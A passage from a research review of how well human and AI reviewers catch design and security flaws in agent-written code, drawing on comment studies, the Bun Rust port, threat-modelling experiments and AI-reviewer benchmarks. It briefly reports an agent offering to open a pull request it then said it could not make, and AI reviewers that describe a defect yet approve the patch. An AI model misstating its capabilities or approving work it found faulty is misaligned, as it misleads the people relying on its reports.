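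*Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (Haider and Zimmermann, 2026) covered a much larger set of 19,450 comments on 3,177 agent pull requests. Software first grouped the comments by vocabulary, and GPT-5 helped merge the groups into 12 themes. A smaller language model, Gemma 3, then assigned each comment one theme. Its labels matched a human annotator's on 78.6% of 571 test comments.

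None of the 12 themes is design. The closest is refactoring, which accounts for 14.0% of comments and covers unused code, redundancy and simplification as well as restructuring. The largest theme, at 38.5%, combines new features, logic and functional correctness, and its keywords include "pattern" and "approach". A comment that a new feature belongs in another module could plausibly fit either theme, so design's share of comments could be well below 14% or somewhat above it.

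It is also unclear how many of these comments people wrote. Haider and Zimmermann don't describe removing comments by AI reviewers, and Duma and colleagues found that agents wrote 71.6% of the review comments on agents' pull requests in the same collection. The themes may therefore reflect what AI reviewers write at least as much as what people write.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei et al., 2026) does separate the two. It covers 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, dating from 2022 to November 2025. Only 6,519 of these (2.3%) began with a person reviewing an agent's code, so the evidence on this question is much smaller than the full dataset.

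Zhong and colleagues used the language model GPT-4.1-mini to sort the first comment of each conversation into nine types taken from Bacchelli and Bird's earlier study. The model agreed closely with a human annotator (Cohen's kappa of 0.85, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Again, none of the types is specifically for design. Comments on structure count as "code improvement", which also covers style and clarity and makes up about half of human comments. Concerns about effects elsewhere in the system count as "external impact", and questions about design decisions count as "understanding".

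Questions aimed at understanding the code are the most relevant to design. They made up 31% of people's first comments on human-written code but only 17% on agents' code. Comments that made a suggestion without asking a question or pointing out a weakness rose from 11.7% on human-written code to 32.6% on agents' code. Reviewers seem to give agents more instructions and ask them for fewer reasons. This makes sense if they don't expect a useful answer, but asking "why does this need its own database?" is a good way to discover that nobody considered whether it did. Another possible explanation is that agents got simpler tasks, which raised fewer questions.

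Conversations about agents' code were also 11.8% longer, but some of the extra discussion is about managing the agent, so the added length doesn't necessarily reflect more careful review. In one 16-comment conversation, a reviewer asked an agent to split a pull request in two. The agent offered to create the second pull request and then said it couldn't, and the reviewer complained that it should have said so before offering.

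### Comments that point outside the diff

In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) measured how often reviewers bring up code that the diff doesn't show. The measurement, made in October 2026, covered 92,042 comments by people on agents' pull requests. A program picked out the names of files, functions and other items in each comment and looked them up in the project as it stood before the change. A comment counted if a name matched something outside the files the pull request changed.

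By this measure, 6.5% of comments pointed to existing code outside the change. In one project, an agent had changed a single file, and the reviewer's whole comment was "Use rootedParentOf util function." The reviewer knew that this function already existed in a file the diff didn't show, and so prevented a small piece of duplication. A comment that the gift-card change would break jobs/sales_tax.py would also count.

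Names can also match by coincidence, so Farrag looked up the same names in unrelated projects of similar size. Only 1.1% to 1.4% of comments matched there. The program also missed many real references, such as those that describe a function without naming it. In a check of 600 comments, it found an estimated 59% of the references on agents' pull requests, and about 82% of those it reported were correct. If those rates hold, the true share is roughly

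6.5% × 0.82 ÷ 0.59 ≈ 9%

This is only a rough correction, because the check turned up just 21 missed references across agents' and people's pull requests.

The 6.5% figure shows that some reviewers use knowledge of the wider system when they review agents' code. It doesn't measure how many comments were about design, because nobody classified the comments by topic. A comment that points to an existing function, for example, may prevent duplication or just settle a naming question. The files that reviewers named do seem relevant, since pull requests later changed them nearly 12 times as often as other files in the same folders.

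Such pointers were only somewhat more common in larger projects, even though those have more code that an agent could overlook. Each tenfold increase in the number of code files multiplied the odds of a pointer by 1.35, which would raise a share of 6.5% to about 8.6%. Most of the rise was between small and medium-sized projects. Above 1,500 code files there was no clear increase, though the estimate is imprecise. The rise was about the same for people's pull requests (odds multiplied by 1.41) as for agents' (1.40), so larger projects may just give reviewers more to refer to, whoever wrote the change.

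Farrag also counted agents' work that developers had submitted from their own accounts, and 53% of the comments were on such work. In their comparison, Zhong and colleagues identified agents' work by the account that opened the pull request, so they would have counted these submissions as human-written. If so, the real differences between reviews of agents' code and people's code could be larger than the ones they report.

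### When maintainers judge patches that pass the tests

For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three open-source Python projects whether they would accept code that had passed its tests, which studies of comments can't show. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. They worked on GitHub much as they normally would, but weren't told who or what had written each patch.

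The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original fixes written by people, which the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of them. METR used this rate as a baseline and divided each model's approval rate by it, so a model with 34% of its patches approved would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' patches that passed the tests.

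Maintainers gave one main reason for each patch they rejected: it didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or its code quality was poor, for example because the code was wordy or ignored the project's standards. None of these reasons is specific to structure, so the study doesn't count structural rejections separately. A patch with hidden coupling might count as breaking other code, and one that put a function in the wrong module might count as poor quality, alongside patches with bad formatting.

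The agents' patches probably contained few design-level flaws, because the original fixes changed only about 17 lines on average. An agent can easily break a local convention in 17 lines, but it has little opportunity to divide a system badly. The agents also couldn't revise their patches after feedback, as a human author would. These models are older than the ones that write most agent code today.

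The human reviewers objected to a lot of code that had passed the tests, which is still fairly encouraging. But they also rejected almost a third of the fixes that their own projects had accepted, which suggests their judgments are inconsistent. On average, they rated those fixes about 90% ready, so much of the disagreement was probably about finishing touches. Even so, it makes a single maintainer's verdict a weak standard for deciding whether a flaw is real.

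None of these studies planted design flaws in agent-written code and counted how many of them human reviewers caught. But Yu and colleagues have identified agents' patches that pass the tests and violate a design constraint. Researchers could give patches like these to maintainers, as METR did, and count how often the maintainers object to the violation. This would measure how often reviewers catch fairly local design flaws. Testing whether they catch flaws in how a system is divided would require much larger changes, and each review would take much longer.

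### The Bun port: too much code to read

Some changes by agents are so large that nobody can read them in time. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to another language, Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, puts the original at 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and the translation took 11 days. At an assumed reading speed of 400 lines an hour:

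- 535,496 lines ÷ 11 days ≈ 48,700 lines a day
- 48,700 lines ÷ 400 lines an hour ≈ 122 hours of reading a day

At 400 lines an hour, fifteen people would have had to read for eight hours a day to keep up. That rate is generous. At the 150 lines an hour of Fagan's inspections, the reading would take about 325 hours a day. Both estimates are also low because they use the length of the old program, while the pull request added more than a million lines.

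The median developer in the survey by Newman and colleagues spends 6 to 10 hours a week on review. At 10 hours a week and 400 lines an hour, that developer would need about two and a half years to read 535,496 lines once, with no time to work out how the files depend on each other.

Sumner relied instead on tests and AI reviewers. Bun already had a test suite with a million assertions (statements about what the program should do). The suite was written in a third language, so it could test the Rust version without being rewritten. At least two AI reviewers also examined every piece of code. Each was a separate copy of Claude that saw the change but not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, and its only job was to find reasons the code was wrong. One reviewer noticed that the new code freed a block of memory while another library was still using it, which took a one-line change to fix.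 When Sumner found a recurring problem, he changed the instructions that produced the code instead of correcting each case by hand.

None of these checks targeted design, but the port needed less design review than its size suggests. Sumner kept the old architecture so that the Rust code would look like a direct translation of the Zig code. The agents therefore had little reason to invent a new structure, though they probably carried over any hidden coupling in the original.

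The main new design question was which part of the program owns each piece of memory and when to free it, because Rust enforces strict rules about this. Before the translation began, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's existing patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Claude also proposed how long each field in the data structures should keep its memory, and AI reviewers checked the proposals. Sumner read over these documents himself, then tried the process on three files before applying it to all 1,448. So a person reviewed the most important design decisions, even though no one could have read all the code.

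Most large projects by agents don't have these advantages. A new system has no old architecture to copy and no existing test suite, so the agent makes many more design decisions and there are fewer ways to check them. Sumner also knew Bun extremely well because he wrote its first version. He works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and has owned Bun since December 2025, so he had an interest in the port's success.

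The port seems to work. In July 2026, Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside the released version of Claude Code and concluded that the new Bun was already running on millions of devices. Such wide use should expose crashes and wrong results quickly, but it reveals much less about whether the code will be easy to change. Sumner planned to make the code more like ordinary Rust after the next release, which will be a better test of its structure.

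## Whether review catches insecure data flows

Security researchers have measured how many known flaws people find, both in code and in designs. In the experiments on code, most of the flaws fit within a few lines. An insecure data flow is harder to find when every line is correct but a check is missing.

### A shared application with no separation between customers

Suppose the company behind the imaginary shop starts renting its software to other shops. All the shops share one application and one database, and each row in the orders table has a shop_id that records which shop it belongs to. Developers call customers who share a system like this "tenants" and the separation between them "tenant isolation".

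A coding agent adds a page where shop staff can look up an order by its number. The page checks that the user has logged in, then runs this query:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE order_id = ?`

The page's query doesn't limit results to the user's own shop, so staff at one shop could see another shop's orders. The query is valid and returns the requested order, so every test passes if the test data contains only one shop. A developer can fix this by adding the condition `AND shop_id = ?` and taking the shop ID from the user's login.

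This fixes the line-level bug but not the design-level flaw, which is that separation depends on every query having the condition. Suppose 200 queries read shared tables, and each has an independent 99% chance of including it. The chance that none of them lacks it is:

- without review: 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%
- if reviewers catch half of the omissions: 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

Reviewers would have to catch about 97% of the omissions to raise that chance to 95%. Enforcing the rule once, for example in the database, is much safer because a query without the condition then can't return another shop's rows.

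Security analysts look for flaws like this with a data-flow diagram, which shows where data comes from, where it goes and where the system stores it. Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, list five kinds of element in these diagrams: external entities (such as users), processes, data stores, data flows and trust boundaries. A trust boundary separates parts of the system with different levels of privilege, so data or requests that cross it need to be checked.

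A simple diagram of the order page has one box each for shop staff, the page and the database, with arrows between them. The trust boundary is between the staff and the page, and the login check protects it. There should also be a boundary between one shop's data and another's, but it is easy to leave out because staff at every shop have the same level of privilege and the diagram shows them all as one box.

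A reviewer who sees only the diff has even less information. To notice the flaw, they have to know that the table holds several shops' orders, that staff from all the shops can open the page and that staff shouldn't see other shops' orders. They also have to know that nothing else in the system keeps the orders separate, which is probably the hardest part because the same query would be fine if the database enforced the separation.

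The flaw may also not exist yet when someone reviews the page. If the software served only one shop at the time, the query was safe until a later change let a second shop sign up. That change may not touch the order page. *An Empirical Study of Static Analysis Tools* (2024) similarly notes that real vulnerabilities may need code from several commits before they are complete.

### How many security flaws reviewers find in code

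*Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) cites OWASP's view that security review is probably the most effective single technique for finding security bugs early. But it also cites Edmundson and colleagues' warning that manual review could be impractical because it may take several reviewers to find one vulnerability.

*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) had 146 participants review a Java change of about 140 lines. Most were software developers, and 105 had at least three years of professional experience. Nobody told them that the experiment was about security.

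Each participant's change had one of two vulnerabilities, both caused by a failure to check input. Eighty participants got an SQL injection flaw, in which the program builds a database command from a user's text, so the text can alter the command. This is one of the best-known vulnerabilities, and 52 of the 80 (65%) found it. The other 66 participants got a less familiar flaw, in which the program accepted a number without checking that it was in a sensible range. Only 14 (21%) found it. The paper's text gives 18%, which doesn't match its counts.

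The change also contained an ordinary bug, which 56% of the second group found. So they were paying attention, but they were much less likely to notice the unchecked number.

Braz and colleagues then told participants who had missed the vulnerability that the code contained one, without saying what it was, and let them look again. Another 13 people found the SQL injection and 7 found the unchecked number. That raised the share who found the flaw to 81% for the SQL injection and 32% for the unchecked number. Sixty of the 146 participants never found the flaw in the code they reviewed. Eight of those who missed the unchecked number said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

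A second experiment tested whether it helps to mention security from the start. For *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) had 150 participants review 160 lines of user registration code. The code had two vulnerabilities. It wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file when a database error occurred, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated algorithm.

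| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the outdated algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security issues | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Look for security issues, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Look for security issues, with a 7-item checklist made for this change | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Asking people to look for security issues made a very large difference. The checklists added nothing statistically significant, even though each had items that pointed to the two vulnerabilities. (The 68% comes from the paper's count of 28 out of 41, which the paper prints as 61%.)

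The password in the log is the closest of these flaws to an insecure data flow, since it moves a secret to a place that other people may be able to read. Only one of the 33 participants without security instructions found it. That person worked at a bank whose staff regularly got warnings about sensitive data in logs. Another participant, who had been told to look for security issues, pointed out that how serious the leak was depended on who could read the logs and who could read the database. Reviewers need that information to assess a trust boundary, but they couldn't get it from the diff.

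Some of the reasons people gave for missing the flaws also matter for design review. One participant had focused on structure, readability and architecture instead of security. So if AI leads reviewers to focus more on design, as Newman and colleagues' respondents reported, they won't necessarily find more insecure data flows. Another participant assumed that someone would do a separate security assessment, and a third expected that the algorithm could be set elsewhere in the software. A reviewer who made the same kind of assumption would approve the order page, because the database might well be keeping the shops' data separate.

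In both experiments, reviewers had all the code they needed to find the flaws. To find the flaw in the order page, they would also have to learn how the rest of the system works, so detection rates would presumably be lower. Asking reviewers to look for security issues might still help by prompting them to check what keeps the shops' data separate.

### Security defects that reviewers caught and missed at Chromium OS

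Experiments use small, self-contained changes, but Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) studied reviews from a real project, Chromium OS, a large open-source operating system whose developers review every change. In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, they compared 516 reviews that caught a security defect with 374 that missed one.

| Kind of defect | Reviews that caught one | Reviews that missed one |
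|---|---|---|
| Use of a dangerous function | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release a resource properly | 71 | 4 |
| Poor synchronisation | 109 | 13 |
| Exposure of a resource to parts that shouldn't have it | 15 | 35 |
| Poor access control | 8 | 58 |
| Poor input validation | 9 | 72 |
| Failure to verify that data is authentic | 0 | 13 |

Paul and colleagues collected the caught and missed defects in different ways, so the 8 out of 66 (12%) in the access-control row is not a reliable detection rate. They found the caught defects by searching review comments for security-related words, and the missed ones by tracing 239 fixed security bugs back to the changes that introduced them. If the word search found only half of the access-control defects that reviewers caught, the real figures would be 16 out of 74, or 22%. Defects that nobody has discovered yet would lower the rate.

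The differences between kinds of defect are more informative. Reviewers caught 71 failures to release a resource and missed 4, but they caught only 8 access-control defects and missed 58. The ratio of caught to missed defects is almost 130 times as high for the first kind. The two searches would have to be extremely uneven to produce that gap, and the search words did include "permission", "privilege" and "authenticate". The perfect record on dangerous functions is less convincing, since a dangerous function that never led to a reported bug wouldn't count as missed.

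Paul and colleagues conclude that reviewers tend to catch defects they can recognise from a few lines and to miss those that require running the code or understanding much more of it. This fits most of the table well. A reviewer can spot a dangerous function by its name, but poor access control is often a missing check, and to notice it a reviewer has to know who can reach the code. Synchronisation mistakes are a partial exception. They often depend on how separate parts of a program run at the same time, yet reviewers caught most of them, perhaps because developers of an operating system are used to looking for them.

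In the study's statistical model, reviewers were also more likely to miss a defect when the change touched more directories, and less likely to miss one when they had done a larger share of the file's earlier reviews. More surprisingly, reviewers who had done more reviews overall were more likely to miss a defect. Knowing the particular code seems to help more than general reviewing experience, though the most experienced reviewers may have received the hardest changes.

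### Threat modelling, or security review of a design

In threat modelling, analysts look for security problems in a system's design, ideally before anyone has built it. A common method is Microsoft's STRIDE, which takes its name from six categories of threat:

- spoofing: pretending to be someone else
- tampering: changing data without permission
- repudiation: being able to deny having done something
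- information disclosure: seeing private data
- denial of service: making the system unavailable
- elevation of privilege: gaining access that one shouldn't have

The analysts draw a data-flow diagram and list their assumptions about security. For each element of the diagram, they then consider the threat categories that apply. For example, they check a user for spoofing and repudiation, and a process for all six categories. For each combination of element and category, they consult a catalogue of more specific threats and write down the ones that apply.

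This could help with the order page because the analyst has to ask about information disclosure even though nothing on the diagram looks wrong. But the method also could hide the flaw, because analysts may treat several elements of the same type as one to avoid repetition. If they merge the staff of all the shops, they lose the boundary between one shop's staff and another's.

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen tested STRIDE on 57 master's students. The main results come from 41 of them, who worked in ten teams to find threats in the design of a digital publishing system. They had about 50 pages of documentation and spent an average of 25 person-hours per team. On average, 81% of the threats they reported were real (precision), but they found only 36% of the threats the researchers had expected them to find (recall).

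The average of 0.36 overstates how well the typical team did, because one team found 53 of 55 threats. Without that team, the average would be 0.29. The weakest team found 8 of 60. Scandariato and colleagues found no link between the time a team spent and the number of real threats it found, and the students didn't seem to realise how many they had missed.

The researchers decided which entries in the STRIDE catalogue applied to the system and used them to work out the expected threats. This gives the study a total against which to measure the threats each team found, which most research on review lacks. But a flaw specific to one system may not be in any catalogue, and missing it wouldn't lower a team's score.

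Later experiments suggest that the high precision doesn't always hold. Mbaka and Tuma asked 45 master's students, mostly in pairs, to analyse a home monitoring system in about two hours. Students who went through the diagram by element averaged a precision of 0.40, and those who went through it by interaction (each exchange between two elements) averaged 0.43. Mbaka and Tuma were repeating an experiment by Tuma and Scandariato, in which 110 students in larger teams averaged 0.62 by element and 0.58 by interaction. Precision in the later experiment was low partly because a threat without a written description counted as wrong. Mbaka and Tuma didn't measure recall.

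All these participants were students, and most of those in the replication were new to secure design. Experienced analysts may do much better, since Mbaka and Tuma mention a study of 25 practitioners that used a different method and reported very high accuracy.

The quality of the diagram also matters. *Introducing Systems Thinking as a Framework for Teaching and Assessing Threat Modeling* (2024) describes a course in which some student teams drew only a high-level diagram that didn't include all the components and trust boundaries. If a boundary isn't on the diagram, analysts have little reason to ask what protects it.

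### Do people find more flaws in a design or in code?

| Experiment | Participants | What they reviewed | Precision | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braz and colleagues, 2021 | 146, mostly developers | Code, with no mention of security | Not reported | 65% and 21% |
| Braz and colleagues, 2022 | 33, mostly developers | Code, with no mention of security | Not reported | 3% and 21% |
| Braz and colleagues, 2022 | 117, mostly developers | Code, for security issues | Not reported | 46% and 62% |
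| Scandariato and colleagues | 41 students in 10 teams | A design, for threats | 81% | 36% |
| Tuma and Scandariato, as reported by Mbaka and Tuma | 110 students in teams | A design, for threats | 62% and 58% | Not given |
| Mbaka and Tuma | 45 students, mostly in pairs | A design, for threats | 40% and 43% | Not measured |

The code and design tasks are too different for a comparison of their results to mean much. People who look for security issues seem to find a larger share of them in code (46% and 62%) than in a design (36%). The code reviewers were mostly developers looking at 160 lines with two planted flaws. The design teams were students, and each team had about 60 threats to find, none of which the researchers had planted. Three of these teams analysed the whole system and seven analysed a part of it.

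The design teams also had the advantage that about four people could pool their findings. If four code reviewers each had an independent 46% chance of finding the password in the log, the chance that at least one would find it would be 1 − 0.54⁴, or 91%. The benefit would be smaller in practice because reviewers tend to miss the same things, but a team's rate still isn't comparable with an individual's.

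The best argument for looking at the design is that STRIDE specifically covers the kinds of defect that reviewers at Chromium OS missed, such as poor access control. An experiment would have to present the same flaw in code and in a design to show whether people actually find it more often in the design. Threat modelling can also only find flaws in the design the analysts are given, so if an agent builds something different from the diagram, even a perfect analysis of the diagram won't reveal it.

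### Working but insecure code from agents

Reviewers of agents' code will probably encounter insecure data flows often, because agents frequently write code that works but isn't secure. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code and ran new tests, including some on thirteen current models.

The BaxBench benchmark has a model write the server side of a web application, checks that the program works, and then runs real attacks against it. According to Kadam, the attacks succeeded on around half of each model's correct programs. Another benchmark, SusVibes, gives coding agents tasks from real software projects. SusVibes reports that most of the working solutions were insecure, even when the request included hints about the vulnerability.

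In Kadam's own tests, newer and more capable models wrote more secure code, yet the strongest agents still wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten SusVibes tasks. That share counts all tasks, including those the agent failed, so if an agent produced working code on eight in ten tasks, half of its working solutions would be insecure.

Nobody reviewed the agents' code before the security tests, so these results don't show what reviewers would let through. They also don't separate design-level flaws from line-level bugs. But they mean that a reviewer can't treat passing tests as a sign that data flows safely.

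People may also be overconfident about such code. Kadam cites an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. The assistant was much weaker than today's agents, but there is no obvious reason why better-looking code would make people more suspicious.

### Security omissions that began in the plan

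Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, traced how security flaws get into agents' code. They ran seven agent systems on 150 Python tasks that involved either writing secure code or repairing a known vulnerability, and had 1,030 results after excluding failed runs. They looked for "silent failures", results that pass the functional checks but leave a security weakness. An automatic security check flagged 252 candidates, and the researchers confirmed 170 of them by hand.

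In 82 of the 170 cases (48%), the agent left out a protection the task needed. In 52 it introduced a new vulnerability, and in 36 it added a protection that was too weak. Many of the omissions were line-level, such as an unsafe function the agent had left in place. In 22 cases a whole security control was missing, and in 9 the code was safe only under conditions that nobody had specified, such as trustworthy input from another system. These two groups are the closest to design-level flaws.

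Four of the seven systems split the work between several agents with different roles. In one task, the program had to send users files they asked for. The planner divided this into reading the file and formatting the response, but didn't mention that users should only get files from a certain folder. The engineer followed the plan, and the reviewer approved the program after checking that it did everything the plan called for.

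In 87 of the 115 silent failures produced by systems with several agents, the flaw first appeared in the plan or the design and then got past a reviewer. Bai and colleagues suggest that agents are more reliable at passing on what the code should do than what it should protect against. A reviewer that compares the code with the plan cannot notice a requirement that the plan left out. Human reviewers face the same problem when a task description omits the requirement to separate the shops.

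The 87 cases don't show how often AI reviewers miss security flaws. If a reviewer caught a flaw and the engineer fixed it, the final code was safe and the case isn't among the 170, so the number of flaws caught this way is unknown.

It is also less certain that the omissions started in the plan. Bai and colleagues assigned each flaw to the earliest role whose output showed it. But a plan that doesn't mention a protection isn't necessarily the source of the flaw, because a good engineer might add the protection anyway. When a protection is missing at every stage, this method tends to attribute the flaw to the first stage.

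All seven systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so current agents may do better. The researchers added no security instructions beyond those in the tasks. Such instructions made a big difference to human reviewers, so it would be worth testing whether a reviewer agent told to look for missing protections would catch more.

Flaws where the protection was present but too weak may be the most misleading, because a reviewer who finds a check in the right place might assume that it works. These flaws also had the highest average score on the researchers' estimate of how easily someone could exploit them, at 17.7 compared with 10.7 for omissions. This rough estimate is based on patterns in the code.

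### A team that checked for missing separation

The shop's problem with shared orders is very similar to one that a small development team described in *Context Before Code* (Shuvo, Islam and colleagues, 2026). The team used AI to build a learning platform where organisations could create separate projects, each with its own users, documents and AI assistant. The team had listed isolation between projects as a requirement before coding began.

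Early versions of the AI-written code did not limit database queries to the user's own project, which could have let people in one project see another project's data. The developers noticed and added the missing checks. In their experience, the code usually lacked isolation rules unless the prompt spelled them out.

To confirm the separation, they created several organisations and tried to reach one project's data from another, through both the user interface and the API. They also inspected the code to verify that the queries and login checks enforced the rules. They tested a second system, which searches academic documents, by uploading documents with different permissions and searching from several accounts.

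This is good evidence that people can catch a missing boundary in AI-built software when they know it should be there. The developers had written the requirement, so they had information that a reviewer of the order page would lack. Shuvo and colleagues don't say how many queries lacked the condition, or whether they first found the problem by reading the code or by running it, so their report gives no detection rate. A data leak from an AI-built application that its owner published without review wouldn't give one either, because no reviewer had a chance to catch the flaw.

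The team says its fix was to add explicit project checks to the code. If nothing else enforces the separation in the database, the next query an AI tool writes will need the same check, and someone will have to notice if it's missing.

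## What AI reviewers catch and miss

An AI reviewer could check every new query for the missing condition, because it doesn't get tired and can search the whole codebase. The first AI reviewers couldn't. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 tools that GitHub projects could install in January 2025. A typical tool took the diff, often split it by file, put it into a prompt for a language model and posted the answer as comments. Eleven tools added details such as the pull request's title, description or programming language. No model can confirm a flaw from this input alone if the evidence is in an unchanged file.

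Newer AI reviewers are agents that can explore the code. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, each agent received a copy of the repository along with the diff, title and description, and could open files, search them and run code. Most runs began with a command that shows the change or its history. Reading and searching made up 75% of all steps, and running code made up 8%. The median run by Claude Opus 5, the best reviewer in the study, took about 35 steps.

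In the imaginary shop's gift-card change, an agent could see that the checkout code now writes a different value to amount_due, search for other code that reads that column, and open the tax job. A person could run the same search but would need a reason to, since each extra file takes time to read. An agent can look through many files in a review that costs about $3, so it can search without suspecting a particular problem. It would still have to work out that the tax job needs the full price.

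The agent then writes a list of findings, ranked by severity. It may leave out design comments, because the standard prompt encourages agents to report only important findings, and a circular dependency that breaks nothing today will presumably rank below a crash. Asking for a more comprehensive list raised the share of bugs caught by 4 to 6 percentage points for three of the models, but made almost no difference for Opus 5.

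### How many known bugs agents find

CRBugBench, the benchmark from the same study, has 1,800 review tasks, each with a bug that people have confirmed. A thousand come from 98 open-source projects, and 800 from two very large repositories at one company. In half of the open-source tasks, a human reviewer spotted the bug before the merge, and in the rest people found it only afterwards. An agent gets credit if one of its first five findings matches the bug, as judged by a vote of three language models.

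On the open-source tasks, Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before the merge and 64.2% of those found later, or 71.9% overall. Five months earlier, the best model, Opus 4.6, caught 47.7%. Newer models have come out since, so today's figure is probably higher.

Agents did worse on some kinds of change:

| Condition | Odds of catching the bug multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Larger diff (one standard deviation, on a log scale) | 0.59 |
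| More kinds of change mixed together, such as code, tests and settings | 0.80 |
| Pull request that fixes a bug, compared with one that adds a feature | 0.52 |
| Bug visible in the diff itself | 2.62 |

The last row matters most for design. If an agent catches 60% of the bugs that need evidence from outside the diff (odds of 1.5), it would catch about 80% of similar bugs that are visible in the diff (odds of 1.5 × 2.62 = 3.93). Only 22.8% of bugs in the company's repositories were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects, and agents' performance was up to 25.5% lower on the company's repositories. The difference in visibility explained about a fifth of that performance gap.

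Six leading models opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of their runs, commented on that file in 80.2% and correctly identified the bug in 56.2%. Most misses therefore happened after the model had opened the right file. But the 95.6% figure is weak evidence that models search well, because the file with the bug is usually part of the change and so is easy to find. For the gift-card change, it would be the checkout file, which a model could open without ever looking at the tax job.

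Agents also tended to accept written claims about the code. In one task, from the browser-testing project Selenium, every model accepted a faulty condition because it was described as correct in both a code comment and the pull request description. This could be a bigger problem when an agent writes the change, because it may also write a confident description of it.

### Few design flaws in bug benchmarks

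The 71.9% detection rate is for bugs, not design flaws. Like the benchmark by Pereira and colleagues, CRBugBench excludes refactoring and links each later fix to a single pull request, so the shop's circular dependency wouldn't qualify.

Even the tax problem might be left out. Once someone reported that the tax total was too low, a developer might fix it by editing the tax job. Tracing the edited lines would then lead to the pull request that created the job, which was correct at the time, rather than to the gift-card change that broke it. A later filter, which checks whether the traced lines introduced the bug, would probably discard the case.

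Pereira and colleagues also discarded any bug that an AI filter couldn't infer from the code alone, which removes much of the hidden coupling. Even so, the best systems they tested found only about a third of the remaining bugs. This may be partly because most of those systems worked from the diff without exploring the repository. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) turned issues raised by human reviewers into automatic tests and found that AI reviewers identified about 40% of those issues. But a comment such as "this function belongs in another module" is hard to turn into a test, because the program behaves the same either way.

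CRBugBench gives one hint about design. People's odds of catching a bug, relative to agents' odds, were 2.7 times as high for bugs that affected maintainability as for ordinary functional bugs. People did relatively worse on severe bugs and reliability problems. CRBugBench excludes requests for refactoring, so it covers only maintainability problems that looked like bugs. People's advantage on purely structural problems could be larger or smaller.

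### Different bugs from the ones maintainers fix

In benchmarks built on pull requests, agents already know where to look. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had agents search whole projects instead. They took the code of 20 projects from the start of 2025 and collected 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. The agents examined the old code a few files at a time, with access to the rest.

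The best run found 20.8% of these bugs, and at most 8.1% of any agent's findings matched one. Most of the other findings were still real. In a sample, a panel of AI judges confirmed 84% of the unmatched findings as bugs, and a human grader agreed with the panel on 93% of the findings that neither called inconclusive. The agents were mostly finding different kinds of bug:

| Kind of bug | Share of maintainers' fixes | Share of agents' findings |
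|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic or comparison | 9.9% | 18.5% |
| Extreme or empty value not handled | 9.1% | 13.9% |
| No code for a kind of input the program supports | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Entry missing from a lookup table | 5.1% | 0.7% |
| Wrong type in the public interface | 4.5% | 1.1% |

A missing table entry is closer to hidden coupling than to a typical line-level bug, such as a wrong comparison. Say the code in one file can read ten file formats, but a table in another file lists only nine. Every line in both files is correct, and a reader notices the problem only by comparing the files. Agents could open both files, so lack of access doesn't explain why they reported so few bugs of this kind.

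Agents may be able to detect such problems despite these results. Maintainers tend to fix what users complain about, and users complain when a format doesn't work. Paina and colleagues also collected only fixes to program behavior, so an unmaintainable structure wouldn't appear in either column. Still, the agents' tendency to find local faults is a reason to expect them to do worse on design than on bugs in general.

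### Reviews that describe a defect and approve the change

A reviewer can notice a problem and let it through anyway. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 to review 90 agent-written patches for Django. All 90 had passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a later check of the labels. Each model reviewed each patch at three effort settings and could read the project and run its own tests.

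The models accepted between 45% of the wrong patches (Opus at high effort) and 78% (Haiku at low effort). Shen and colleagues then had Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 check whether each review of a wrong patch described the defect that made it wrong, without telling them which model had written the review:

| Verdict on a wrong patch | Named the defect | Named part of it | Didn't name it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
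| Rejected | 146 | 23 | 36 | 205 |
| Accepted | 111 | 64 | 115 | 290 |

AI reviewers named the defect in 257 of the 495 reviews (52%), but they also rejected the patch in only 146 of those (29% of all reviews). A team that uses the verdict to block changes automatically, without reading the comments, would miss the defects named in the other 111.

Many of the 290 acceptances may have been reasonable, though. In 32 of the 55 cases, the bug report contained no request for the behavior that the stricter test checks, and in only 6 did it contain a clear one. Opus at medium or high effort accepted only one of the patches in those six cases. The judgments about what the bug reports requested came from a language model, and nobody checked them by hand.

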